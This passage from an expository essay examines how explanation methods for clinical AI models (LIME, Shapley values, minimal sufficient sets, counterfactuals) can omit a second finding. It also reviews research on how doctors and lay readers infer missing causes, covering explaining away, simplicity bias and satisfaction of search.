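LIME, another common method, runs the model on altered copies of the record and fits a simple formula to the scores, usually one that adds up a fixed amount for each cue. If all four combinations in the original model count equally, the best fit is

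score ≈ 0.3125 + 0.425 × shadow + 0.425 × urine,

where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The slope for the shadow is the average score with it (0.95) minus the average score without it (0.525). With two cues and equal weights, the slopes always match the Shapley values, but this is not generally true with more cues.

The formula predicts 0.74 for a patient with one cue and 1.16 for a patient with both, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. Adding a fixed amount for each cue cannot describe a score that rises with the first cue and stays level with the second. In practice, LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the real record. If the weight halves with each cue removed, the slopes fall to 0.28 and the prediction for the patient with both cues falls to 1.04. As the weighting becomes more local, the slopes approach zero, which is also the result of removing one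 cue at a time.

For the model that needs both cues, the slopes are also 0.425, but the constant is −0.11 instead of 0.31. Only the constant distinguishes the two formulas, and a chart of slopes omits it. Some displays include it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) note in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* that an earlier user study gave participants LIME's constant and the formula's own prediction. A reader who saw a prediction of 1.16 beside an actual score of 0.95 would at least know that the formula fits badly.

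### How a small difference hides the second infection

The exact tie between the cues in the original model is artificial. In the variant with a stronger shadow, the shadow adds 0.85 if it comes first and 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.455. The urine adds 0.80 or 0.01, so its value is 0.405. A chart of both values would show bars of nearly equal length. A screen with room for only the top cue would omit the urine, even though its Shapley value is 89% of the shadow's.

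A hospital record can contain hundreds of values, so most displays show only some of them. Leaving values out is more dangerous when evidence is duplicated. Suppose the record contains the X-ray image, the written description and a billing code for pneumonia, and any one of these, or the infected urine, is enough for the model to raise the score to 0.95. Each of the four cues has a Shapley value of 0.85/4 = 0.2125. Pneumonia receives three quarters of the credit because the hospital recorded it three times. A list of the top three cues could contain only the three records of pneumonia and omit the infected urine.

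For Shapley values and linear fits, then, whether the second premise holds depends mostly on how the explanation is displayed. The calculation credits both cues, and the explanation becomes one-sided when someone shortens it.

### Methods that return a minimal sufficient set

Some methods return a sufficient set directly. Marques-Silva describes a method that starts with every cue in the record and tries dropping each in turn, putting a cue back only if the output could change without it. This takes one check per cue, but each check can be very slow for a complex model.

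For the fictional patient, the program drops whichever cue it tries first. If it starts with the urine, it drops that cue because the shadow still guarantees a score of 0.95. It then keeps the shadow, because dropping both cues could let the score fall to 0.10. The resulting explanation reports only the shadow, as in the original example. If the program had started with the shadow, it would have reported only the urine, so the order of the columns in a database could determine which infection the doctor reads about.

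Here the second premise is true even without the display shortening anything. In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) compare Shapley values with minimal sufficient sets, and find that many methods for finding such sets return only one by design. The study uses small rule-based models because a reader can check exactly how they work.

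One of their models scores the taste of a beer from a written review. For the review "Tastes good, refreshing", the score is 0.6. Either "good" or "refreshing" is enough for that score, provided that "Tastes" is also there to show what the praise refers to. The example has the same structure as a fever together with either a shadow or infected urine. The two methods give:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing} |
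| Shapley values | Tastes 0.4, good 0.1, refreshing 0.1 |

The three words can be added in six orders. "Tastes" completes a sufficient set in four of them, so its Shapley value is 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.4. Each of the other words does so in one, which gives 0.1. As Camburu and colleagues point out, these values do not show whether the model needs both "good" and "refreshing" or only one. The values would be the same for a model that scored 0.3 with "Tastes" alone and reached 0.6 only with all three words.

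A single minimal sufficient set has the opposite weakness. Someone who sees only {Tastes, good} knows that the score does not need "refreshing", but not that "refreshing" could have replaced "good".

Camburu and colleagues argue that neither kind of explanation is the only correct one, and suggest that users might learn more from both together. For the fictional patient, a minimal sufficient set shows that the shadow is enough, and a Shapley value of 0.425 for the urine shows that the model also responds to it. A reader could work out that the urine is a possible alternative to the shadow, but only by using both results.

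They also report that methods that blank out parts of the input can list sufficient sets the model did not use. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. If a program blanks out every word except "Tastes" and the second "amazing", the model applies the praise to the taste because no other aspect is left. The pair then looks like a sufficient set, although the model did not use the second "amazing" to score the taste in the full review, so a longer list of sufficient sets is not always more accurate.

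The result also depends on how much the score may move before it counts as different. Suppose a method ignores changes of up to 0.02 in the variant with a stronger shadow. The shadow alone suffices because it gives 0.95 instead of 0.96, but the urine alone does not because it gives 0.90. Even a method that listed every minimal sufficient set would omit the urine. If the method instead checked whether the score reached the earlier alarm threshold of 0.5, it would find both cues.

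### The smallest change that reverses the output

A counterfactual explanation of the original model's alarm includes both infections because only removing both findings reverses the output. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) studies the number of features in the smallest change that reverses an output, which it calls the "minimum change required". That number is two for the original model and one for the model that needs both cues.

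If the model needs both cues to sound the alarm, removing either one is enough to silence it. A counterfactual method that returns only one change will then leave out a cue. For example, it might report that the alarm would not have sounded without the shadow, and omit the urine. Methods that return one minimal sufficient set leave out a cue when either cue alone would trigger the alarm. Developers rarely know in advance whether the model will need both cues or only one for a given patient's record, so using only one of these methods is risky.

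### Experiments on redundant features

Experiments have tested whether explanations reveal redundancy in whole datasets, but not in single patients. Chen and colleagues describe a 2020 user study in which Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists two explanation tools, including SHAP. The researchers had planted faults in the data, including two features that carried the same information. Three of the 11 mentioned redundant features. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it is unclear how much the tools helped.

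Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 with a small neural network in place of the participants. For each question, the network received 1,000 records from US census data, along with an income model's predictions and the explanations for them. It had to judge whether the dataset contained the redundant pair. The researchers varied how many of the records had matching values in the two features:

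| Information given to the network | Accuracy, 10% of records redundant | Accuracy, 90% of records redundant |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 74.7% | 99.7% |
| LIME | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Predictions only | 57.6% | 58.8% |

LIME was no more useful than the predictions alone, and both were close to guessing. SHAP values clearly contained a pattern that revealed the redundancy, at least to a program trained on many labelled examples.

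The result gives little reassurance about a doctor with one patient, because the network saw a thousand explanations at a time and a doctor usually sees one. For another planted fault, in which an average had replaced missing values, the network's accuracy with SHAP fell from 100% with 1,000 records to 63.2% with a single record. People also did much worse than the network on that fault, answering correctly 67.4% of the time when they saw SHAP results for 1,000 records. Chen and colleagues did not test people on redundant features. The redundant features in their experiment also carried the same information, whereas the patient's two cues come from different organs.

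More recently, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) try to remove the credit that redundant features receive. In *MCIR*, they measure what a feature adds beyond a small group of related features, which they call its neighbourhood. If U is the information the feature provides about the model's output once the neighbourhood is known, and J is the information the feature and its neighbourhood provide together, the score is 2U/(U + J). It is 0 if the feature adds nothing, and 1 if all the information comes from the feature.

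MCIR did well on simulated household electricity data that contained near-copies of important features. It gave the copies and other stand-ins 1.3% of the credit, while a measure based on Shapley values gave them 66%. In a separate test, the researchers added up to 40 near-copies of the most important feature, and MCIR's ranking of the original features changed less than the ranking from a simpler measure of information. With just five copies, however, only the simpler measure kept the ranking intact. The researchers describe their results on real data as mixed.

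Sengupta and colleagues designed the score for whole populations, and it can differ sharply from what is true of one patient. Suppose one patient in ten has a shadow, one in ten has infected urine, and the two are unrelated. If each cue is the other's neighbourhood, both score 0.75 for the original model. The scores are high because most patients with one finding lack the other, and for them the model depends on the finding they have. The fictional patient has both, so either cue is redundant given the other.

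An X-ray image and a written description that always agree would each score 0, because each adds nothing to the other. A reader could conclude that the model ignores pneumonia. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that, without further information, no statistical measure can identify which of two exact duplicates is the original. Their method may help a developer simplify a model's inputs, but it is not suited to a doctor, for whom redundant evidence may point to a second disease.

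### The case for short explanations

There are good reasons to report only one minimal sufficient set. Watson and colleagues expect people to prefer explanations with fewer conditions, other things being equal. Marques-Silva goes further and equates interpretability with explanations that are short and contain nothing that could be removed. A complete list could also be too long to use, since some decisions have a very large number of such sets.

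A minimal sufficient set also guarantees that every patient with the same values for those cues will receive the same diagnosis from the model, as Sonna and Grastien (2026) emphasise in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*. SHAP and LIME offer no comparable guarantee. Neither do methods that find sets by sampling the model's behaviour, because the sets they report are usually not sufficient, according to Marques-Silva.

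This defence works when the question is whether the output was justified. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor needs only one good reason for the alarm. The defence also works when the omitted cue calls for the same treatment as the reported one. It fails when someone needs to know everything the model responded to, such as a doctor choosing treatments or an auditor checking whether a model ever relies on a patient's postcode.

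Sonna and Grastien define a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. The urine does, so it cannot be left out on the grounds that it is irrelevant. A minimal explanation contains only relevant cues, but it may omit some of them. The only remaining argument for the omission is brevity, and writing "shadow or infected urine" instead of "shadow" adds only three words.

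Their own experiments suggest that this kind of omission may be common. In a dataset of 569 breast tumours, they identified a pair of findings that occurred only with a positive label. They then checked whether each of three models could reach the same diagnosis from the patient's other findings. The best model could do so in about 86% of the 180 cases with the pair, so an explanation from that model could easily have left out the most decisive evidence in the record.

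The medical meaning of this result is doubtful because the authors seem to have reversed the labels. They count 357 positive diagnoses, but 357 is the number of benign tumours in this dataset. The result also does not show that the pair alone was sufficient for the model. On heart disease data, the equivalent figure was much lower, under 6% for the best model.

Sonna and Grastien propose two standards for such cases. The strict standard requires every minimal sufficient set to contain the critical finding, while the relaxed standard requires only one to contain it. If the infected urine is the critical finding, the original model fails the strict standard and passes the relaxed one. But a model can pass the relaxed standard even if the doctor sees only a set without the critical finding, so that standard protects the patient only if the explanation includes a set that contains it.

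Watson and colleagues let users specify an order of preference among sufficient sets, which could determine the set reported when an explanation has room for only one. A hospital could rank findings by how urgently they need treatment, so the explanation would report the infected urine rather than the shadow. This would reduce the harm to the fictional patient, but the explanation would still omit the pneumonia.

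### Outputs and likely misreadings

The table lists each method's output for the fictional patient under the original model, except in the row for the top cue, which uses the variant with a stronger shadow. The misreadings are mistakes a hurried reader could plausibly make, not experimental findings.

| Method | Output | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one cue at a time | shadow 0, urine 0 | The model used neither finding. |
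| Gradient, with a capped score | shadow 0, urine 0 | Neither finding matters to the score. |
| Shapley values, both shown | shadow 0.425, urine 0.425 | The alarm needed both findings, so treating one infection will remove half the risk. |
| Shapley values, top cue only | shadow 0.455 | The urine was normal. |
| Linear fit, equal weights | slopes of 0.425 and 0.425 | The score would fall by 0.425 if one infection cleared up. |
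| One minimal sufficient set | shadow | Nothing else in the record supports the alarm. |
| Smallest counterfactual change | remove the shadow and the infected urine | The alarm needed both findings, so treating either one is enough. |

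## What people infer about causes an explanation leaves out

The third premise is that a doctor who reads an explanation mentioning only the shadow will assume there is no kidney infection, or stop looking for one. This inference may be partly reasonable, because finding one cause of an alarm makes a second cause less likely. How much less likely depends on how the explanation method works, which the doctor usually doesn't know.

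### What the doctor should conclude

Suppose that 20% of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, 10% have an infected, blocked kidney, and neither infection affects the chance of having the other. Each infection always leaves its cue in the record, and either cue sets off the alarm.

| Infections | Patients | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia only | 180 | yes |
| Kidney infection only | 80 | yes |
| Both | 20 | yes |
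| Neither | 720 | no |

Before the alarm, the probability of a kidney infection is 0.10. The alarm sounds for 280 patients, and 100 of them have a kidney infection, so the probability rises to 0.36. If the doctor then learns only that the patient has pneumonia, 200 patients remain, and 20 of them have a kidney infection, so the probability falls back to 0.10.

Psychologists and statisticians call this fall "explaining away". The pneumonia accounts for the alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a kidney infection. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* that the probability falls all the way back to its starting value only if the known cause guarantees the effect. If each infection set off the alarm 80% of the time, the probability would fall only to 0.12, because a patient with both infections would be a little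 more likely to trigger it than one with pneumonia alone.

Explaining away therefore cannot bring the probability below 0.10 in this example. Any further fall has to come from the fact that the explanation could have mentioned the urine but did not. How much this omission lowers the probability depends on how the explanation was produced. The table gives four ways a doctor could come to read only "shadow on the X-ray".

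| Source of the explanation | Patients with this explanation | Of these, with a kidney infection | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method always reports every cause | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| The method picks one cause at random when both are present | 190 | 10 | 0.05 |
| The method always reports the shadow when both are present | 200 | 20 | 0.10 |
| The model ignores urine, and the method reports everything the model uses | 200 | 20 | 0.10 |

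The third row matches the method that drops cues in a fixed order and happens to try dropping the urine result first. The fourth row describes the earlier model that never learned to use urine results, so readers can't infer anything about the kidney from the omission.

Suppose the doctor orders a kidney scan whenever the chance of a blocked, infected kidney is above 2%, which means accepting up to 49 unnecessary scans to find one infection. If the method picks a cause at random, scanning all 190 patients would find 10 infections, and 180 of the scans would be unnecessary. That is 18 unnecessary scans for each infection found, so the doctor should order the scan. A doctor who believes that the method always reports every cause will put the probability at 0 and won't order the scan, and 10 patients will go home with a blocked, infected kidney.

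The doctor can make this mistake without being certain that the explanation lists everything. If they are unsure which of the two methods is in use, being more than about 63% confident of this before reading the explanation is enough to bring their estimate below 2%. Without an explanation, the same doctor would have known only that the alarm had sounded, and would have ordered the scan based on an estimate of 36%.

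### Whether people explain causes away

In experiments, people who learn of one cause usually lower their estimate of another by too little, and sometimes they raise it. Cruz and colleagues asked participants to imagine islands where several kinds of mosquito carry a disease. Participants learned that someone had the disease and that an infected mosquito of one kind had bitten that person, then judged whether this made a bite from a second kind more likely, less likely or neither. The 37 people in the analysis chose the correct answer, "less likely", about 35% of the time, roughly what guessing would produce. The correct decrease averaged only about 4 percentage points, so some may have thought it too small to count. When participants learned instead that the first kind had not bitten the person, the correct increase was 16 points, and about two thirds of the answers were right.

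A small effect cannot fully explain why people revise their beliefs too little. Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, taught people about two independent causes of one effect by showing them sample cases. When the effect was present, learning that one cause was also present should have lowered the probability of the other by 11.4 percentage points. Participants did not lower it enough, and more time to answer did not reduce the error. *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, a 2021 review of reasoning in legal cases, also concludes that people facing competing causes sometimes revise their beliefs in the wrong direction and generally revise them too little.

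These results count against the third premise. A doctor with the same habit would overestimate the chance of a kidney infection after learning of the pneumonia, and so would be too likely to order a scan. But the researchers always asked about the second cause by name, whereas someone reading an explanation that mentions only the shadow has to think of a kidney infection unprompted.

### The appeal of a single cause

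Other studies have tested which explanation people prefer when several fit. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) had students play the doctor of an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two others each caused only one. The students chose the most satisfying explanation from a list of single diseases and pairs of diseases.

In the first experiment, some of the 48 participants chose between one disease and two without being told how common any of them was, and 96% of this group chose the single disease. This may be sensible, since two uncommon diseases will rarely strike the same patient by chance. In the second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 had one of the other two diseases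 and 620 had the other. If those two are independent, about 504 aliens have both, ten times as many as have the single disease. Even so, 39% of the students given these numbers chose the single disease, as did 71% of students across all eight versions.

The students' choices shifted with the frequencies about as much as they should have, but the students chose as if they had believed beforehand that the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this bias, because 69% of the students solved a problem that required the same kind of multiplication, and they were hardly more likely than the others to choose the pair.

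In a third experiment, 108 students saw the aliens' test results on a series of screens instead of reading totals, and 63% chose the single disease. Lombrozo then asked them how common each disease was. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. In the version where the pair of diseases was twice as likely, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, and those who had chosen the pair estimated it at 8%. Where the pair was ten times as likely, the estimates were 29% and 10%. Lombrozo thinks committing to the simple explanation distorted the students' memory, because the error appeared only in the versions where that explanation was improbable.

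Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked 233 adults to estimate each of the probabilities that go into such a judgement. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants put the chance that a random alien would have the single disease at 33, and the chance that it would have both of the others at 23. They also thought the single disease more likely to produce the symptoms (81 versus 66). Both beliefs favour the single disease, but when the analysis allowed for them, participants still rated it about 27 points more probable. In a second study, 233 people were given the probabilities, and the preference shrank but did not disappear.

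If doctors had the bias that Lombrozo measured, it could change the decision about the scan. When the method picks at random and the explanation mentions only the shadow, the odds of a kidney infection are 10 to 180, or 1 to 18. A fourfold bias against the second infection would lower the doctor's estimate to 1 to 72, a probability of 1.4%, and the doctor would skip the scan despite understanding the explanation method perfectly. But this depends on the size of the bias. Lombrozo's 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 6, and at the lower end the probability would be 2.4%, just enough to justify the scan.

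The bias also weakens considerably when people know how often the causes occur together. In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, students also read how many aliens had each pair of diseases, and 17% chose the single disease. In the second experiment, where students saw the same frequencies without this added information, 61% did. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one reduced the bias much less, if at all (46% chose the single disease). Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes seven later experiments with 2,820 participants in which statistical information often reduced the preference for simple causes and sometimes reversed it.

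It also matters what people count when they judge simplicity. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) compared the number of causes in an explanation with the number it leaves unexplained. In one version of the paper's alien task, two diseases together produced the symptoms, and a third disease could cause both of these diseases. Participants could say that the alien had all three, or that it lacked the third and had developed the other two independently. The first answer includes more diseases but leaves only one unexplained, and 83% chose it. In another version, both answers left one disease unexplained, and 44% chose the one with more diseases.

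These percentages come from only 36 people, after 32 others failed questions that checked their reading or understanding. In a second experiment, the 291 people analyzed also preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes. Participants behaved as if they had initially given the explanation with one unexplained cause a probability of 0.69.

By this measure, pneumonia and a kidney infection that arose separately would be an unattractive joint explanation, because neither accounts for the other. A doctor who suspected that bacteria had spread from the kidney to the lungs could trace both infections to the kidney, and might accept the second more readily.

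### Two causes that are each enough

Most of these experiments offer one cause of two effects against two causes that produce one effect each. The fictional patient's alarm is a single effect with two causes, and either is enough to produce it. Liquin and Lombrozo (2019), in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, tested that arrangement directly. Each of their 544 adult participants read one simple and one complex explanation for one of three arrangements:

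| Arrangement | Preference |
|---|---|
| One cause or two, explaining two independent effects | strongest for the single cause |
| One cause or two that are jointly sufficient, explaining one effect | modest, for the single cause |
| One cause or two that are independently sufficient, explaining one effect | for two causes |

People preferred the explanation with two causes in the arrangement that matches the patient. Lombrozo's earlier percentages and the calculation that lowered the probability to 1.4% therefore cannot be applied to this alarm. If anything, a reader who saw "pneumonia" and "pneumonia and a kidney infection" side by side might well favour the second.

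The preference for two causes sometimes reversed when Liquin and Lombrozo specified how common the causes were and how reliably they produced the effect, and matched the explanations on both. This may be because people otherwise assume that two causes make the effect more certain. In the fictional patient, the second infection adds no certainty, because the shadow alone guarantees the alarm. A doctor who knew this would have less reason to prefer two causes, but doctors rarely know it about a model, and they rarely know how common the causes are. The result appeared in a conference abstract that gives the direction of each preference but not its size, so it is hard to say how many people would prefer each explanation.

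The third premise can't rest on a general human preference for single causes, because that preference seems to disappear in the very case where the premise depends on it. The premise survives only as a narrower claim about people who see a single explanation. Liquin and Lombrozo's participants saw both explanations and could prefer the longer one, but the doctor sees only an explanation with one infection in it and may not notice that the longer one is missing.

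The patient's symptoms might also lead the doctor back to favoring a single disease. If fever is the only symptom, either infection could explain it. If the patient also had a cough and pain in one side, a single disease that seemed to explain all three symptoms would appeal to the doctor as it did to Lombrozo's students.

### Causes that nobody mentions

An explanation that mentions only pneumonia may leave open whether the patient also has a kidney infection, or it may imply that they don't. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo write in *Inside Ockham's Razor* that ordinary conversation allows both readings, and that people may take an unmentioned cause to be absent if the context makes that cause salient. They call an explanation "agnostic" if it leaves other causes open and "atheist" if it rules them out.

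To find out which way people reason, they built a case where the two readings favour different answers. An old clock runs slow and skips hours. One fault always causes both problems, and two other faults each cause one of them. Participants compared two options, stated explicitly as the first fault without the other two and the other two without the first. All three faults were either rare, each occurring in 20% of clocks, or common, each occurring in 80%.

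| Frequency of each fault | First fault, without the other two | Other two faults, without the first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% |

When the faults are common, few clocks lack two of them, so the pair is four times as likely as the single fault. Anyone who overlooks the words "without the other two" will compare 80% with 64% and choose the single fault.

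The first study had 291 participants, about half of whom judged which option was more likely to have caused the problems. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favour the single fault, their average rating was 1.84 when faults were rare. It should have been equally negative when faults were common, but it was still 1.13. Of the 96 people whose answers showed a pattern for both frequencies, 43% always preferred the single fault and 14% switched correctly. A follow-up study that asked about all eight combinations of faults also found that people preferred the single fault when faults were common.

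People therefore paid little attention even to absences that the options stated, so they seem unlikely to draw firm conclusions from an unstated one. This counts against the version of the third premise in which the doctor infers that the kidney is healthy. It fits much better with the version in which the doctor stops looking. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo count people as reasoning agnostically even if they temporarily fail to think of the other causes. A doctor who doesn't think of the kidney won't order a scan, and the blocked kidney will be just as dangerous as if the doctor had ruled it out.

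In the clock example, adding either of the other faults to the first would change nothing, because the first already produces both problems. The researchers' second study, with 389 participants, compared cases like this with cases in which an additional cause would have changed the outcome. In one case of the second kind, a storeroom was missing exactly four ounces of machine oil. One machine takes four ounces and two others take two each, so refilling all three would have used eight. The bias towards a single cause was weaker when the absent causes would have changed the outcome. In a third study, the researchers reduced the bias by describing the absences as causes that produce other effects.

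Overdetermination puts the doctor in the worse position. Once the shadow is in the record, the infected urine makes no difference to the alarm, so thinking about the alarm gives the doctor no reason to consider the urine, although thinking about the treatment would.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

The studies described so far used aliens, mosquitoes and clocks, and none involved an explanation of a model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested what people conclude from explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. Their 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and most knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each one as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement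 but not the other, for which the correct answer was "impossible to infer".

| Kind of explanation | Correct about what it conveyed |
|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% |
| Chart of each feature's overall importance | 68% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a decision tree | 50% |

On statements that went beyond the explanation, participants did best with smallest-change explanations out of the four kinds, but even then only 39% recognised that they could not tell. People who correctly answered more questions about an explanation's content did no better on these statements.

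The chart of two features is the closest match to the fictional patient's case. The researchers chose the two features at random from those the model used, and told participants in the accompanying text that everything else stayed fixed. A typical statement was that these two features had influenced the person's result more than any of the other five. Many participants accepted such claims, apparently assuming that the features shown mattered most. An explanation method that picks arbitrarily between the shadow and the urine encourages the same assumption.

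Participants who misread an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. The difference was statistically significant for the chart of overall importance and for the model itself, but not for the other two kinds of explanation. Readers who draw an unfounded conclusion may therefore feel no need to check it.

Part of this may come from the format, since people answering a questionnaire may be reluctant to say they can't tell. Participants chose that answer for about two of the eight statements, though it was right for four. Xuan and colleagues also never asked whether a feature missing from the explanation was normal. Their study shows that readers infer more than an explanation supports, in a medical setting and with accurate explanations, but whether they take "not mentioned" to mean "absent" remains untested there.

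### From lay readers to clinicians

None of these samples consisted of doctors. Lombrozo's participants were students, most of the later studies recruited members of the public online, and Xuan and colleagues state that their intended audience was not medical professionals.

Doctors should be less biased towards a single disease than the participants in the experiments, because they know that diseases can occur together. Sometimes they also know how often, as with bacteraemia in children with malaria, and Lombrozo's fourth experiment suggests that knowing this removes most of the bias. For less studied pairs, such as pneumonia and a blocked kidney, a doctor is unlikely to know the figure.

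Doctors also face a different decision from the participants in the experiments, who were mostly asked for the best or most likely explanation. A doctor can reasonably regard pneumonia as the best explanation and still order a scan because a 5% chance of a blocked kidney is too high to ignore. Doctors can also read the rest of the record, including the laboratory results that show the infected urine, whereas Lombrozo's students had nothing further to look up.

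General education probably helps only a little. In Xuan and colleagues' study, each step up a five-step scale of education was associated with 0.17 more correct answers out of four on the statements that went beyond the explanation, so the top and bottom of the scale differed by less than one answer.

Expertise might make people more likely to misinterpret an omission. When an explanation cites only a "shadow on the X-ray", a layperson has no particular reason to think about kidneys, but a doctor who has been wondering about the patient's kidneys may expect any competent explanation to mention infected urine if the model had found it. The doctor may then take the omission to mean that the model did not find it. This follows from Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's remark about salient causes, but they did not test it on doctors. More direct evidence comes from studies of radiologists searching images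 for a second abnormality and of clinicians working with AI advice.

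## Whether naming one finding stops the search for a second

A doctor whose screen shows only "shadow on the X-ray" could miss the fictional patient's blocked kidney in two ways. The doctor might confirm the shadow, start antibiotics and never open the urine result. Or the doctor might open it, see signs of infection, and blame them on a contaminated sample because pneumonia already explains the fever.

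The doctor who never opened the urine result stopped looking. In radiology, this error is called satisfaction of search, in which people miss a second abnormality more often once they have found a first. The doctor who read the result and dismissed it made a different error, premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis early and giving little further thought to alternatives. Displaying the result in larger type might help the first doctor but would do little for the second.

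### Missed abnormalities on the same image

Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, trace the idea to work by Tuddenham and Smith in the 1960s. Both thought that a radiologist who has found one abnormality feels satisfied that they understand the image and stops searching too soon. Researchers have since found the effect in X-rays of the chest, abdomen and skeleton and scans of patients with multiple injuries. The effect may account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error. Students with no medical training also show it when they search for Ts on a screen of Ls.

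For about 30 years, nobody tested the explanation behind the name. In 1991, Berbaum and colleagues took chest X-rays that each contained a real abnormality and added an artificial nodule to half of them. Radiologists missed the real abnormality more often when the nodule was there, but they spent just as long on the image. A later study tracked radiologists' eyes and found that their gaze rested on the real abnormality for just as long whether or not an artificial one had been added. That looks more like a failure to recognise the abnormality than a failure to search for it.

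An experiment from 1995 suggested the opposite. Radiologists who had up to 30 seconds per X-ray spent less time searching images with several abnormalities. But they ran out of time on more than 80% of readings, so Adamo and colleagues find the result hard to interpret.

### Rival explanations

These results led researchers to propose other causes. One is that finding a target biases people towards similar targets. In a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed the second item more often when it differed from the first in colour or category, and least often when the two were identical. They still missed some identical items, so similarity doesn't fully explain the misses. If this bias carries over to patient records, a doctor who has just seen the fictional patient's lung shadow would be primed to notice more lung shadows rather than a urine result.

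Another possibility is that the first target uses up attention and memory. People missed fewer second targets when the program removed the first one from the screen after they had found it. Clutter around a target made people miss it more often if they had already found another, but not if it was the only target. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model, keeps the first finding prominent while the map is on the screen. These experiments did not test heat maps, but if this explanation is right, heat maps could make people miss more second findings.

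Early stopping also has some support. People who search for less time after finding one target miss more second targets, even after controlling for their attentiveness in a separate task. People search longer when they expect another target. But eye tracking shows that they rarely stop immediately after finding the first one. Adamo and colleagues conclude that none of the three accounts explains all the evidence.

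### An experiment that did find early stopping

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. A scene could contain an easy face, a hard face, both or neither. To make the comparison fair, the researchers created each pair of one-face scenes by deleting one face from a two-face scene. Participants clicked on every face they found and decided when to stop, with an average of 30 seconds available per scene.

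| | 60 lay participants | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hard face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found the hard face when an easy face was also there | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time before giving up, having missed a lone hard face | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up, having found only the easy face of two | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

The last figure for radiologists includes the time they took to report the easy face, because a programming error prevented the researchers from subtracting it, so the true difference is probably larger. Experience in reading images did not visibly protect the radiologists from the effect, although 18 people are too few to say whether it is really stronger in them than in lay people.

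The lay participants' times also suggest why the 1991 study found no early stopping. Reporting a face took about four seconds. If that time is included, participants spent 16.88 seconds on scenes where they found only the easy face and 16.90 seconds on scenes where they missed a lone hard one. A study that timed the whole reading would therefore have concluded that people do not stop early. A 2013 study of chest CT scans fits this explanation. Its readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on all the other slices, with no significant difference in the total.

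Early stopping is only part of the explanation. Lay participants who searched longer after finding an easy face tended to show less satisfaction of search, but the correlation was −0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people. The other explanations could account for some of the rest, and Hollingworth and colleagues do not rule them out.

Some of the early stopping was also sensible. Each lay participant saw 60 scenes. A third of the 36 scenes with an easy face also contained a hard one, compared with half of the 24 scenes without an easy face. Nobody told participants these proportions, but they could have learned them during the task. Like the pneumonia that makes a kidney infection less likely, finding an easy face was some evidence against a second target. This wouldn't justify stopping early if a patient could lose a kidney because the second target was missed.

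### Settling on a diagnosis too early

The fictional patient's urine result is a line of text in another part of the record, so research on images applies to it only loosely. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates to diagnose 12 written cases each. Some cases contained a striking but misleading detail. For example, one patient with liver cirrhosis had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, which might lead a student to diagnose a recurrence of the cancer.

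Each student saw four cases without the misleading detail, four with it at the beginning and four with it at the end. The researchers gave half marks for partly correct diagnoses, so accuracy is an average score between 0 and 1.

| Misleading detail | Accuracy | Share of diagnoses that matched the misleading detail | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 s |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 s |
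| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 s |

Students read significantly faster when the detail came at the beginning, by about eight seconds for a 150-word case, but not when it came at the end. Al Essa and colleagues take this as direct evidence of premature closure, which earlier studies had only inferred from people's errors. They acknowledge that students may instead have kept reading mainly to confirm their first idea.

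The mistakes fit premature closure less well than the reading times do. A detail at the end misled students almost as often as one at the beginning, even though by then they had read the rest of the case, and the difference in accuracy was not significant. A striking fact can evidently mislead students without cutting their reading short. The instruction to work as quickly as possible and the advice that first impressions are often correct may also have encouraged haste.

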